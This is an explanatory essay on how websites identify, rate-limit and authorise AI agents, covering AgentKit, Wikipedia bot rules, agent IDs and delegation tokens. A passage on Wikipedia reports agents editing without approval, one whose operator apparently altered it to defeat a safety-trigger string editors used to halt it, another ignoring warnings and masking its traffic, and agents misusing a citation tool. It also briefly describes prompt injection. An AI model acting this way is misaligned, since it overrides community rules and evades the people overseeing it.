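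Amazon first asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September. Ten days later, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking the assistant. Muse's users saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had accepted. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, although Meta had said at launch that the assistant cannot see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

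On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin, it accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, and it now relied on contract law rather than hacking law. The case is back in the district court, which does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026. The hacking statutes therefore do not stop Comet from shopping on Amazon, but the contract question remains open.

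Some services need their users to act in person more than Amazon does. Buying a kettle is the same purchase whether the customer or an agent places the order, and Kaba wrote in the letter that agents were welcome if they identified themselves and accepted Amazon's rules. But if a shop can refuse agents by contract for commercial and security reasons, a dating site or an exam board should find it easier to refuse them.

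### Whom a ban shuts out

Disabled people have the most to lose from a ban. Cloudflare points out that what websites call human detection is based on patterns in how people use keyboards, screens and browsers, and that a visually impaired person's screen reader changes those patterns. The forum's 99 false alarms would then not be random, and the same members might be accused repeatedly. A ban could also keep some disabled people from using the site almost entirely, such as someone who cannot use a mouse but can tell an agent what to enter in a form.

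Exams and elections already allow human helpers for people with disabilities. A scribe writes down what a candidate dictates, and a blind voter can have someone mark the ballot. The candidate or voter makes the decisions, and the helper does only the physical work. A service could apply the same test to agents, but it would be hard to enforce because an agent that types a dictated sentence and one that invents the sentence may look identical to the service. Requiring proof of disability would make people reveal medical information to join a forum, while accepting claims without proof would let anyone use the exception.

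Convenience is a weaker reason to allow agents, but it affects far more people. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant booking concert tickets and its user doing so. That view fits acts whose value lies in the result, since the venue sells a seat either way. An exam board, however, needs to know whether the candidate or an assistant produced the answers. A blanket ban on agents is therefore hard to justify for ticket sales, although the seller may still want to limit how many requests each buyer's agent makes.

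A ban also gives people a reason to hide their agents. If a site turns away every declared agent but cannot detect most undeclared ones, only members who break the rule keep an agent's help. A site that admits declared agents for some tasks, such as arranging the time and place of a date, gives members some reason to be open about using them. It would still have to take members' word about who wrote their messages.

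## Counting the person, however many agents act

A service that accepts agents can ration what they use without limiting how many there are. It gives each person a pooled quota, which all agents acting for that person share. Someone who runs fifty agents gets the same amount as someone who runs one or none.

In the forum of 10,000 members, a pooled quota of five posts a day per member would cap the total at 50,000 posts a day, no matter how many members delegate to agents. A pooled quota would also let the honest agent finish ordering the pizza, because it limits the number of requests regardless of how fast they arrive.

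To enforce such a quota, the service has to know which agents belong to the same person. The proposals below are meant to show this without revealing who the person is.

### Vouching for an agent without naming its principal

Adler and colleagues set out the idea in 2024 in response to a deception that rules against hidden bots don't prevent. A fraudster can deploy an agent that identifies itself as an AI but claims to act for a user who doesn't exist. Their example is an imaginary marketplace, TradeHub, where people's assistants post listings, negotiate and arrange meetings. The site starts to attract agents whose supposed owners may not exist. Full identity checks would deter users, so TradeHub lets them vouch for their assistants with personhood credentials, which show that a real person is behind an assistant without revealing who that person is.

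The site can also tell when several agents have the same principal. This helps against frauds in which one person poses as several. A buyer on an auction site might use several personas to make very low offers, so that the seller underestimates what the item is worth. A seller might invent rival bidders to make a real buyer pay more and decide faster. Neither trick works well if the site can see that one person is behind the fake bidders.

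If a principal fails to deal with harm caused by an agent they vouched for, the service can suspend the principal, who then cannot vouch for any agent there for some time. Starting a new agent doesn't get around the suspension, because the new agent would need the same credential.

If vouching is voluntary, the buyer with the low offers can leave the extra agents unverified. Adler and colleagues address this gap with a result from the economics of disclosure called unravelling. Suppose traders on TradeHub treat every unverified agent as average. The most trustworthy principals are better than average, so they gain by verifying their agents. The average among the remaining agents then falls, which gives the next most trustworthy principals a reason to verify theirs. This continues until traders take a missing credential as a sign that the principal has something to hide.

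The argument is sound if everyone can verify easily and cheaply, and if a credential indicates trustworthiness. A personhood credential shows only that a person exists. It becomes evidence of good conduct over time if services reliably suspend people who misbehave. Some honest people will also lack a credential because they have no documents or distrust the issuer. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and they warn that readers may discount what unverified people write. Suspicion of honest people without credentials grows as the market unravels.

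### How AgentKit ties many agents to one person

World, the iris-scanning company, has built the best-known working version. It released a beta of AgentKit, a developer toolkit, in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit extends x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web requests. World says that with payments in place "the missing piece is uniqueness", as quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World Foundation engineer uses the example of ticket sales to argue that charging for access slows agents down, but agents with enough money can still buy up whatever is scarce.

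An agent needs a cryptocurrency wallet to use AgentKit, mainly to identify itself. A wallet consists of a secret key and a public address, and anyone can check whether a signature came from the key for a given address.

The owner first registers the wallet. She must already have had her irises scanned by an Orb, World's scanning device. She runs a short command with the wallet's address, which opens a World ID check. When she passes, the system adds the wallet to a register called AgentBook and pairs it with an anonymous identifier. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, describes AgentBook as a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) that links wallet addresses to verified people. She registers each wallet once and can register many, as Quartz reported at the launch. Every wallet she adds is paired with the same identifier.

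When the agent later requests a page from a service, the service replies with "402 Payment Required", a standard web response, and attaches a challenge, which is a short text containing the service's name, the page, the time and a random value. The agent signs the text with its wallet's key and repeats the request with the signature. According to Worldcoin's *agentkit-x402*, a set of instructions for agents, a challenge expires after five minutes by default, so anyone who copies a signed one can't use it for long. A service can also record each random value and refuse to accept it again.

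The service then makes three checks:

1. Did the signature come from this wallet's key?
2. Which person's identifier does AgentBook give for this wallet?
3. Has that person any allowance left?

If so, the service answers the request and adds one to the person's counter. If not, the agent pays the normal price. A service can also use the same lookup to give human-backed agents unlimited free access or a discount.

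In OAuth terms, this is delegation. The agent signs with its own key, and the owner does not give it her World ID. The exchange shows the service that she backs the agent and how much her agents have already used, but not what she has allowed the agent to do.

### A hundred free requests a month

The search company Exa uses AgentKit to give each verified person 100 free search requests and 100 free requests for page contents every calendar month.

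If Exa gave 100 free searches a month to each wallet instead, someone with fifty agents, each with its own wallet, would get 5,000. Because Exa counts by person, the fifty agents share 100. Creating another wallet takes a moment and costs almost nothing, but it doesn't increase the owner's allowance. To get a second allowance, the owner would need a second World ID, perhaps one rented from somebody else.

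Exa's responses do not show how much of a shared allowance remains. If one agent uses all 100 searches on the first morning of the month, the owner's other agents find out only when Exa asks them to pay. An owner who wants to divide the allowance among her agents has to keep her own count.

Exa's quota limits only free use. An agent that has used up the allowance can keep searching if it pays, and requests made with an ordinary Exa account key bypass the scheme. That suits a company that sells searches and wants to stop people from claiming its free trial repeatedly. A forum, whose members bear the burden of extra posts, would have to refuse further posts once the quota ran out and apply the quota to posts written by hand as well. Otherwise a member could evade it by handing the account to an agent.

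Browserbase's use of AgentKit shows how a per-person count can fail. Browserbase gives registered agents a "Verified" browser, whose fingerprint identifies it as verified to websites. It checks the agent's signature when a session begins but not during the session. The websites the agent visits can recognize the verified browser, but they don't receive the wallet or the World ID. If one person sends ten of these browsers to a ticket seller, the seller cannot tell from AgentKit that they share an owner. A service can enforce a quota pooled across a person's agents only if it looks up the person or gets the result from someone who has.

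### What has happened since the launch

World has announced much more than it has shown in use. World said in its April 2026 account of new products that the login company Okta was planning a service called Human Principal, which would let developers check whether a person is behind an agent. Combined with World ID, the service would support per-person rate limits on agent traffic. World added that its mentions of future products were not commitments.

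In June, World opened AgentKit to people using popular agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and demonstrated it by selling 500 hats, limited to one per verified person. Unchained reports that the agents found the shop through Exa's search, applied a discount and completed the orders, and that buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed every hat. So a pooled quota can govern a real sale from start to finish. Concert tickets would be a harder test, though, since few people would go to much trouble for a second hat. World also sells Concert Kit, which lets artists reserve tickets for verified people, and the band Thirty Seconds to Mars has agreed to set some aside on its 2027 tour.

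World's October offer to banks combines AgentKit with its identity app and a tool that checks for deepfakes on Zoom calls. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) describes it as World's first industry-specific product and reports that partners including Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are exploring how to use it. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, notes that World did not name a bank that had started using it. Banks may have less use for pooled quotas than Exa does. The law already requires them to identify their customers, so they can count each customer's agents without help. They may benefit more from evidence that the person on a video call is real.

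The large adoption figures cover World ID as a whole. World had counted 450 million uses by April, but that total doesn't separate agents' requests from people's own. The number of hats is the clearest figure for AgentKit itself. World's 18 million verified people are about one person in 450 worldwide, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up. A service that required a World ID would turn away nearly everyone. Exa and Browserbase instead offer something extra to those with a World ID, which avoids that problem but still lets agents without one in as paying customers.

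### Whether services can link a person's agents

A pooled quota requires a service to recognise that two agents have the same owner. AgentKit appears to let two different services recognise this too, which a pooled quota doesn't require.

The evidence comes from code published by AgentLair (2026), a service through which agents send email. To request a person's identifier from AgentBook, the code sends the wallet's address and the name of a blockchain, but not the name of the service making the request. If AgentBook uses nothing else, AgentLair and Exa will get the same identifier for the same wallet. Using a different wallet at each service would not prevent this, because all of a person's wallets lead to one identifier.

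A woman might have one agent that shops for her and another that reads and posts on a forum about an illness. Each agent has its own wallet, and neither wallet carries her name, but the shop has her name and address because it delivers parcels to her. If the shop and the forum both use AgentBook and compare their records, they can match the identifiers and link her name to her posts.

They may not even need to cooperate. Anyone can usually read the entries on a public blockchain, so an outsider who knew both wallet addresses could perhaps look up the entries for each. Base's *Verify onchain*, the documentation for a different identity system, warns developers that anything their programs write to the blockchain is permanent and public. It adds that some designs let anyone look up the pairing between a wallet and a person's anonymous code.

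World describes AgentKit as private and anonymous. It is anonymous in that AgentBook doesn't contain a name, but it does not appear to provide the unlinkable pseudonyms that Adler and colleagues require of a personhood credential. World ID itself is much closer to this standard. Its nullifiers depend on the service and the action as well as the user, according to docs.rs' *world_id_primitives*, the documentation for World's code library. In April, World made them single-use to prevent tracking between sites, as Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains. AgentBook's identifier has to last, because Exa's counter would otherwise start from zero at every visit. The difference can be written as:

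AgentBook, apparently: identifier = f(person)

Alternative: identifier = f(person, service)

The second version would support the same quota. Exa would see one lasting identifier for all of the woman's agents, and the forum would see another, with no way to match them. In *zkagent*, the developer hamr0 proposes a system of this kind, in which one passport scan yields a stable, anonymous tag for each website, shared by all of a person's agents. It is still only a plan, with no software to install.

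Using a separate identifier for each service would probably be less convenient. With AgentBook, the owner registers a wallet once, and her agent can then go to any participating service alone. Separate identifiers would have to be computed from the owner's secret. Her phone could do this, but she might have to approve every new service her agent visits. Giving the agent the secret would avoid these interruptions, but it would also hand over her credential. World may still change the design, since its engineer ties a fuller version, AgentKit 1.0, to the new World ID.

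People would still lose some privacy even with a separate identifier for each service. A man who uses one agent on Exa for his job and another for a private legal problem cannot stop Exa from linking the two, because Exa must know that they share an owner to enforce the quota.

### Three issuers, three quotas

AgentKit's beta accepts only people whom an Orb has scanned, so one issuer decides who counts as a person. Self Protocol, another issuer, offers *Self Agent ID*, which registers agents to people who prove they hold a passport and lets a service limit how many agents each person may bring. If Exa accepted both systems but couldn't match their records, someone enrolled in both could claim 200 free searches a month.

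In general, if a service accepts *m* issuers and gives each credential a quota of *q*, then:

largest allowance for one person = m × q

With three issuers, fifty agents belonging to one person could make 300 free searches at Exa. That is three times the intended number, but only 6% of the 5,000 that a per-wallet quota would allow. Most importantly, the total stops growing as the owner adds agents.

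The same holds in the forum, where a pooled quota of five posts a day would cut the 100 delegating members' share from half of all posts to 1%. Now suppose the forum accepts three issuers, and only those 100 members enroll with all three. They could write 1,500 posts a day against 49,500 from everyone else, or about 3% of the total. That is probably tolerable in a forum. The harm would be greater in a sale of 500 hats, where anyone enrolled three times could take three, and a close vote would be worthless if some people had three ballots.

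Services could try to remove the advantage by dividing the quota, allowing 33 searches for each of the three credentials. But a person with only one credential would then get a third of the searches available to someone with all three, and those with one are likely to include people who lack a passport or live far from an Orb. Alternatively, the issuers could check with one another before enrolling anybody. But an iris scan can't be compared with a passport number, so they would need a shared register linking the two. That register would in effect be a single issuer, with more personal data than any of them held before.

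World also plans to accept passports alongside Orb scans. Its engineer describes merging several signals into one layer, which would limit each person to one allowance if World can tell that a passport and a pair of irises belong to the same person. hamr0's plan relies on banned users having no second passport to register with, but people with two nationalities often have one.

Adler and colleagues accept some multiplication because they think a single issuer is worse. A sole issuer can choose which services to support, and a hostile government can silence dissidents by denying them the credential. If enrolment needs special hardware, the government may only have to keep that hardware out of the country. People can also lose access when regulators act to protect their data. The Defiant lists suspensions and investigations of World in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea, and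 reports that Kenya's High Court ruled the company's 2023 collection of biometric data there illegal. Wherever a regulator stops the scans, new users cannot enrol, and a service that accepts only World IDs has no allowance to give them.

A second credential can also restore some privacy. The man with two agents at Exa could register one with his irises and the other with his passport, and Exa would treat them as belonging to different people. That would also give him two quotas, so a service cannot allow the separation without allowing the extra use.

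The number of issuers probably matters less than how careful the worst one is. Three careful issuers can at most triple a person's allowance, while one that sells 1,000 false credentials gives the buyer 100,000 free searches a month. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer might exploit weaknesses in its own system to create fraudulent credentials. A service that discovers this can stop accepting the issuer, but honest people who enrolled only there will lose their allowance too.

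## Giving agents their own identities

A service can give an agent its own account or identifier instead of treating it as an extension of its owner, as a pooled quota does. The agent's operator, the person or company running the software, is responsible for it. Because the agent never posts from a member's account, the service's count of people stays correct and readers can see which posts came from software.

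### Bots on Wikipedia and GitHub

Volunteers have long run programs that do chores on Wikipedia, such as reverting vandalism and renaming categories. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires each operator to create a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot". The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's own account, and the operator must repair any damage the bot does.

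An operator also needs approval for each task. In the request, the operator states exactly what the bot will do, whether it runs by itself and how fast. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short supervised trial before deciding. Applicants should be editors in good standing who know the kind of work they want to automate. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval.

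By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for more, which still allows 28,800 edits a day. For all but the most urgent tasks, the policy also requires bots to run slowly enough for people to review their edits. Operators gain something by being open about their bots, because an approved account gets a "bot" flag, which lifts some technical limits and hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes.

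The policy also covers bots that take instructions from other editors. Ideally, such a bot makes the edit through the requesting editor's account, with that editor's authorisation. If it uses its own account, it must reliably verify who gave the instruction and name that editor publicly.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, makes a similar allowance in its one-account rule. Its terms of service let each person hold one free personal account and one free machine account, which may only perform automated tasks. A human must set up the machine account, accept the terms and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct the machine, but the account's owner remains responsible for what it does.

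### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw. The agent had its own account and had now disclosed that it was an AI, but nobody had approved it. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent acknowledged the lack of approval, and said it chose its own topics and edited without a human reviewing each edit. An administrator blocked the account.

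Because the agent had skipped the approval process, editors did not know who ran it. It later gave a name unprompted, but editors could not easily check it, and revealing it may have broken Wikipedia's rule against disclosing users' identities. Gizmodo identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, who thought the agent could fill gaps in Wikipedia. Editors had meanwhile tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. This worked the first time but not the second, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. If the operator had declared that he ran the agent, editors could have asked him to switch it off.

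Some editors argued that the rule against bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that an agent can edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did, so watching for high speed or volume will not catch it. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which routed its traffic through home internet connections and ignored warnings. They blocked that account too.

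The next day, Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule on AI-written text. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the rule prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite articles, with some exceptions. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the result (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). An AI agent with an approved account and a named operator would therefore still not be allowed to write articles. A separate identity makes an agent easier to supervise, but the community still has to decide what the agent may do.

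Large companies' agents have also operated without being declared. Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) reports that the foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found that OpenAI agents had attempted edits earlier that year without the required disclosure and approval. Some of the edits were apparently attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Other agents had left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, and the foundation could say only that OpenAI "likely" operated them. Wikipedia had grounds to object under its bot policy, but the policy could not make the agents identify themselves.

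### What an agent identifier would contain

An agent that visits many services needs an identifier that all of them recognise. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose one for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one interaction history. They chose this unit because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one of them.

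Their basic identifier has two parts:

identifier = system identifier : instance identifier

The first part of the ID is the same for every session of a given system, and the second is unique to the session. The ID also contains or links to information called attributes. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the developer's description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or that it created.

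They illustrate those links with a man who tells an agent to run a phone scam. The agent starts several others, perhaps at different AI companies, and each calls victims. If the phone company has recorded every caller's ID, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and then, with a warrant if necessary, to the man. Police could probably also find him by tracing network addresses, so the IDs might only save time. He could avoid the IDs by running the agents himself.

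An attacker might alter an ID on its way to a service, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. An encrypted connection prevents tampering, and checking for the company's digital signature exposes forged IDs. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID, the company has to bind it cryptographically to what the agent sends. A genuine ID can still contain mistakes, such as outdated information. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system's published description.

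Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, explain how to connect an agent to somebody who can answer for it. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then links it to the agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's licence plate, which leads to a driver through a registry. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when needed, such as for legal action, or the link could show only that a real person is responsible. The agent can also be linked to others who may share responsibility with its user, such as a manager who reviews its work or the company that employs them both.

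These links carry risks even if the names stay private. A leak could expose users, and that risk alone could deter whistleblowers. A lasting identifier also helps attackers find agents worth hijacking, such as those that regularly make payments.

Agents' owners need a reason to accept all this. The 2024 paper suggests that services could slow down agents without an ID rather than refuse them. The 2025 paper proposes a separate entrance, called an agent channel, with looser limits than the pages people use. The pizzeria could limit its ordinary pages to one request every ten seconds and let identified agents make five a second through the channel. In 2025 such channels also appealed because agents had trouble with websites designed for people, though Chan and colleagues warned that this advantage might not last. Comet now shops through Amazon's ordinary pages, so services probably have to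 attract agents with higher limits and better access.

### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth puts a simpler kind of identity into practice. It identifies the operator rather than the individual agent, in three steps:

1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key on its own website.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs the request.
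3. The website being visited looks up the public key and checks the signature.

In simplified form:

signature = sign(operator's private key, website's name, time signed, expiry time)

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's key. The signature includes the website's name, so nobody can reuse it at another site, and it soon expires, like AgentKit's challenges. It is much better evidence of who sent a request than the browser name, which any program can copy.

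Cloudflare reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare itself were signing requests from their platforms. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the underlying method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group to standardise how bots use the method.

Other standards work also separates agents from users. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as "workloads", a term for programs running on an organisation's systems. Each agent gets a certificate that names it within that organisation. Services cannot recognise an agent by its habits, as they might a person, because it may act differently each time it gets the same instruction.

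Signing requests is easiest for agents that run on the operator's servers, because the private key can stay there. An agent on a user's laptop would have to carry a key that the user could extract, or ask the operator's server to sign each request. Operators who expect websites to refuse their agents also have little reason to sign. If Comet had signed its requests, Amazon could have identified it immediately, as Amazon had demanded, but could also have blocked it more easily.

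The signature also doesn't identify the user, because every customer's requests carry the platform's signature. If one customer's agent floods a forum with spam, the forum can either block the whole platform, including its honest customers, or tolerate the spam while it asks the platform to find the customer responsible.

Blocking whole platforms becomes less workable as they grow. If each customer independently has a probability *q* of being abusive, then for a platform with *n* customers:

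chance of at least one abuser = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one customer in 1,000 is abusive on average, a platform with 1,000 customers has a 63% chance of having at least one abusive customer. With 10,000 customers, the chance is over 99.99%. A forum that blocked every platform after the first abuse by one of its customers would soon have blocked all the large platforms.

The instance identifier in Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal would let the forum block the session that sent the spam, but the spammer could open another. To block the spammer, the forum would need the platform to attach a lasting code for each customer. The platform could use a different code at every website so that sites could not compare records. The forum would also have to trust the platform not to give one customer many codes.

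Cloudflare considers Web Bot Auth's signatures suitable for crawlers and large platforms, which have little need for privacy. It does not want Web Bot Auth to identify users, and favours anonymous credentials for people and the assistants that act for them.

### Registries that anyone can join

A person who runs an agent at home has no large company to vouch for it. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, offers a public registry instead. Each entry contains the agent's name, a description, its public key and the addresses where others can reach it. According to Base, a blockchain network that supports the standard, an owner can register an agent through a web page without writing code. The agent then signs its requests, and services check the signatures against the key in the registry.

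ERC-8004 also defines registries for ratings and validation, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Web 4.0*. They found few projects that explicitly implement it, and only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had been finalized. The standards could still be in wider use, since developers often adopt drafts.

The steps that Base describes include no approval and no check on the owner's identity, so a hobbyist can get the same kind of entry as a large company. An entry lets a service recognise an agent it has dealt with before, as long as the agent keeps its key. It doesn't show who is responsible for the agent or whether the same owner has registered many others. AgentBook, by contrast, pairs each wallet with a person whom World has scanned.

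Adding a certificate to each entry would help only if the certifier checked what it certified. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The same could happen in an agent registry if dishonest owners had the most to gain from looking respectable.

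### Why counting agents does not stop Sybil attacks

A one-person-one-account rule is possible because people cannot duplicate themselves. An owner can copy an agent in seconds, along with its instructions, memory and signing key, and the copies can then do different things. A service that wants to allow one account per agent first has to decide what counts as one agent. The table shows what would happen under four possible definitions if an owner ran 1,000 copies.

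| What counts as one agent | Agents counted | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | 1 | Other customers' agents that use the model count as the same agent |
| The program | 1 | A small change to the code makes a new agent |
| The signing key | 1 to 1,000 | The owner decides how many keys to create |
| The session | 1,000 | Opening a new session makes a new agent |

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) bases identity on the program. Its prototype produces a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran, and uses a biometric check to tie the program to its operator. The proof prevents anyone from secretly substituting different code. But an exact copy of the program can also produce a valid proof, so the proof alone cannot limit the number of copies. To set such a limit, a service would have to count operators.

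Chan and colleagues propose giving each session an ID, with rules for several kinds of copying. A saved session keeps its ID when a user reloads it. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues the conversation from both, each branch gets a new ID linked to the original. A service could use these links to give all the branches one shared quota.

The user can get around this by pasting the old conversation into a new session, which has no link to the first. An AI company could look for such copies by comparing a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive measure may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. Users who run their own models could also avoid that check.

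A quota for each registered agent would therefore fail as a quota per wallet does, because the owner could register more copies to get more posts. This would be a Sybil attack even if all 1,000 identities were genuine and correctly signed. Bans would also fail, because the owner of a banned agent could bring back a copy under a new key.

Wikipedia avoids this because volunteers must approve each bot, and its operator needs a good record, which takes time to earn. GitHub limits how many free machine accounts each person can have, though a valid email address is weak evidence that two accounts have different owners. In both cases, the limit depends on the human who sets up the bot.

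When a company runs agents for its customers, the service also has to choose the right person or organisation to count. If the forum allowed five posts a day per operator, all of OpenAI's customers would share five posts. A fair limit has to apply to each principal, but neither a platform's signature nor an entry in an open registry identifies the principal.

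## Delegation tokens and the chain back to the person

An operator's signature shows which company's software sent a request, but not which customer wanted it. A fourth response is based on the view that a service most needs proof that a particular person allowed this agent to take this action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for anyone dealing with an agent to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has given it the permissions it needs.

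Without delegation tokens, people often give an agent access to their whole account. In *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025), South and colleagues criticise OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, for keeping users' logins as browser cookies. They argue that this made it hard for users to withdraw or restrict the agent's access, or to check afterwards what it had done.

### How a calendar app reads an airline booking

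The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the "allow this app to access your account" pages that many websites show. Suppose Ana wants her calendar app to display the flights she has booked. She could give the app her airline password, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The app would have to store the password, and could use it to cancel flights as well as read about them. Ana could shut the app out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other app that used it. Anyone who broke into the app could steal the password.

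With OAuth, the app gets a limited permission of its own:

1. The calendar app sends Ana to the airline's login page and asks for permission to read her bookings.
2. Ana logs in there and agrees, so the app never sees her password.
3. The airline's authorisation server, which manages permissions, sends the app a code through Ana's browser.
4. The app trades the code for an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission.
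5. The app presents the token to the airline's booking server, which checks it and returns the bookings.

The token has a scope, here reading bookings, and a lifetime, perhaps an hour. The authorisation server may also give the app a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. The calendar can then stay up to date while Ana is asleep. Agents need the same ability, since much of their value comes from working while their principals do something else.

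OAuth alone does not tell an app who its user is. OpenID Connect adds this information, as specified in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023). If Ana signs in to the calendar app with her Google account, Google acts as the OpenID Provider, checks her login and sends the app an ID token, which is a signed statement about the login and the person who made it. A provider can give every app a different identifier for Ana, a protection that AgentBook appears to lack.

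### Three tokens instead of a password

South and colleagues extend this arrangement to agents. Ana logs in to her OpenID Provider, registers her agent there and signs a permission for it. A company that supplies agents could handle the registration automatically when she creates one. The agent then has three tokens to present:

| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | OpenID Provider | Information about Ana, as in an ordinary login |
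| Agent's ID token | OpenID Provider | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | Ana, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, the scope, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation |

Listing an agent's limitations in the optional fields of its ID token can help prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to review a patient's records. The agent logs in with the doctor's basic credentials, so the records system treats it as a doctor and gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment that it cannot watch. Its diagnosis ignores the video, and the doctor may not notice. If the token had listed the limitation, the system could have requested that a human review the video.

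The delegation token is the new part. In simplified form:

delegation token = sign(Ana's key, hash of her ID token, hash of the agent's ID token, scope, expiry, revocation address)

Each hash is a short fingerprint of a token, and it changes if the token changes. An attacker therefore cannot attach Ana's permission to a different agent, or the agent to a different person, without invalidating the signature. Ana can also include a summary of the agent's goal, which helps a website direct the agent to the right page, and an address where services can log what the agent does.

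South and colleagues write that the signature ensures that the user knowingly granted the listed privileges. That claim seems too strong, because the signature shows only that someone used Ana's key. They warn elsewhere that people who see too many permission requests approve them without reading. Ordinary logins also don't give users a key for signing such documents, so Ana's phone or provider would have to keep one for her.

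South and colleagues suggest that AI companies become OpenID Providers themselves or work with existing ones, which need not change anything for the user. They reject the simpler option of writing the user's name into each request an agent sends, because the service receiving it could not verify the name.

A large provider would then see which services each person's agents visit. Using a different identifier at each service stops the services from comparing records, but it doesn't hide the visits from the provider. South and colleagues therefore discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a person or agent can present without involving a central provider each time. These reveal less, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already handles well, such as renewing and revoking tokens.

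### Limits that ordinary software can enforce

The scope field has to describe what the agent may do. Although a written instruction such as "Don't share anything sensitive" would be easiest, South and colleagues consider it too unreliable to be the only safeguard. "Sensitive" means different things in different settings, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make the agent ignore its limits (prompt injection).

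They would rather base the scope on resources, such as files, websites, databases and money. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only, however the agent interprets its instructions. If an attacker tricks the agent into trying to change a file in that folder, the attempt fails.

Such rules are tedious to write, so they propose that a language model draft them. In their example, a user asks to give an agent access to the directories about "projectAlpha" but not to the financial folders. The model finds the relevant folders, allows access to projectAlpha and blocks a folder called "financials2023". The user then checks the list, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

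The weak point is the user's check. If the model overlooks a second financial folder, the user may overlook it too, and the software will enforce the wrong rule. Long policies are harder to check, and they become outdated as people add new folders. South and colleagues leave open how accurately models translate such requests.

Resource limits also fit some tasks better than others. A forum can easily enforce "no more than five posts a day, only on the gardening board", but a list of resources can't express "reply only if you have something useful to add". That instruction has to stay in ordinary language, and the agent may misjudge it.

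### One purchase, from login to receipt

Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy supplies for a party. A purchase might go like this:

1. Ana logs in to her OpenID Provider, which issues her ID token. The agent already has its own.
2. She tells the agent to spend at most $100 by Friday. A model turns this into a list of four shops, a $100 total and an expiry time. She removes one shop and signs the delegation token.
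3. The agent fills a basket with $35 of decorations and presents the three tokens to the shop.
4. The shop checks the signatures, both hashes, the expiry time, and whether Ana has revoked the permission. It also checks that it is one of the three remaining shops.
5. Ana's payment provider confirms that $35 fits within her limit, charges her card and records that $65 remains.
6. The shop sends a receipt listing the goods, the price and the delegation token that authorised the purchase.

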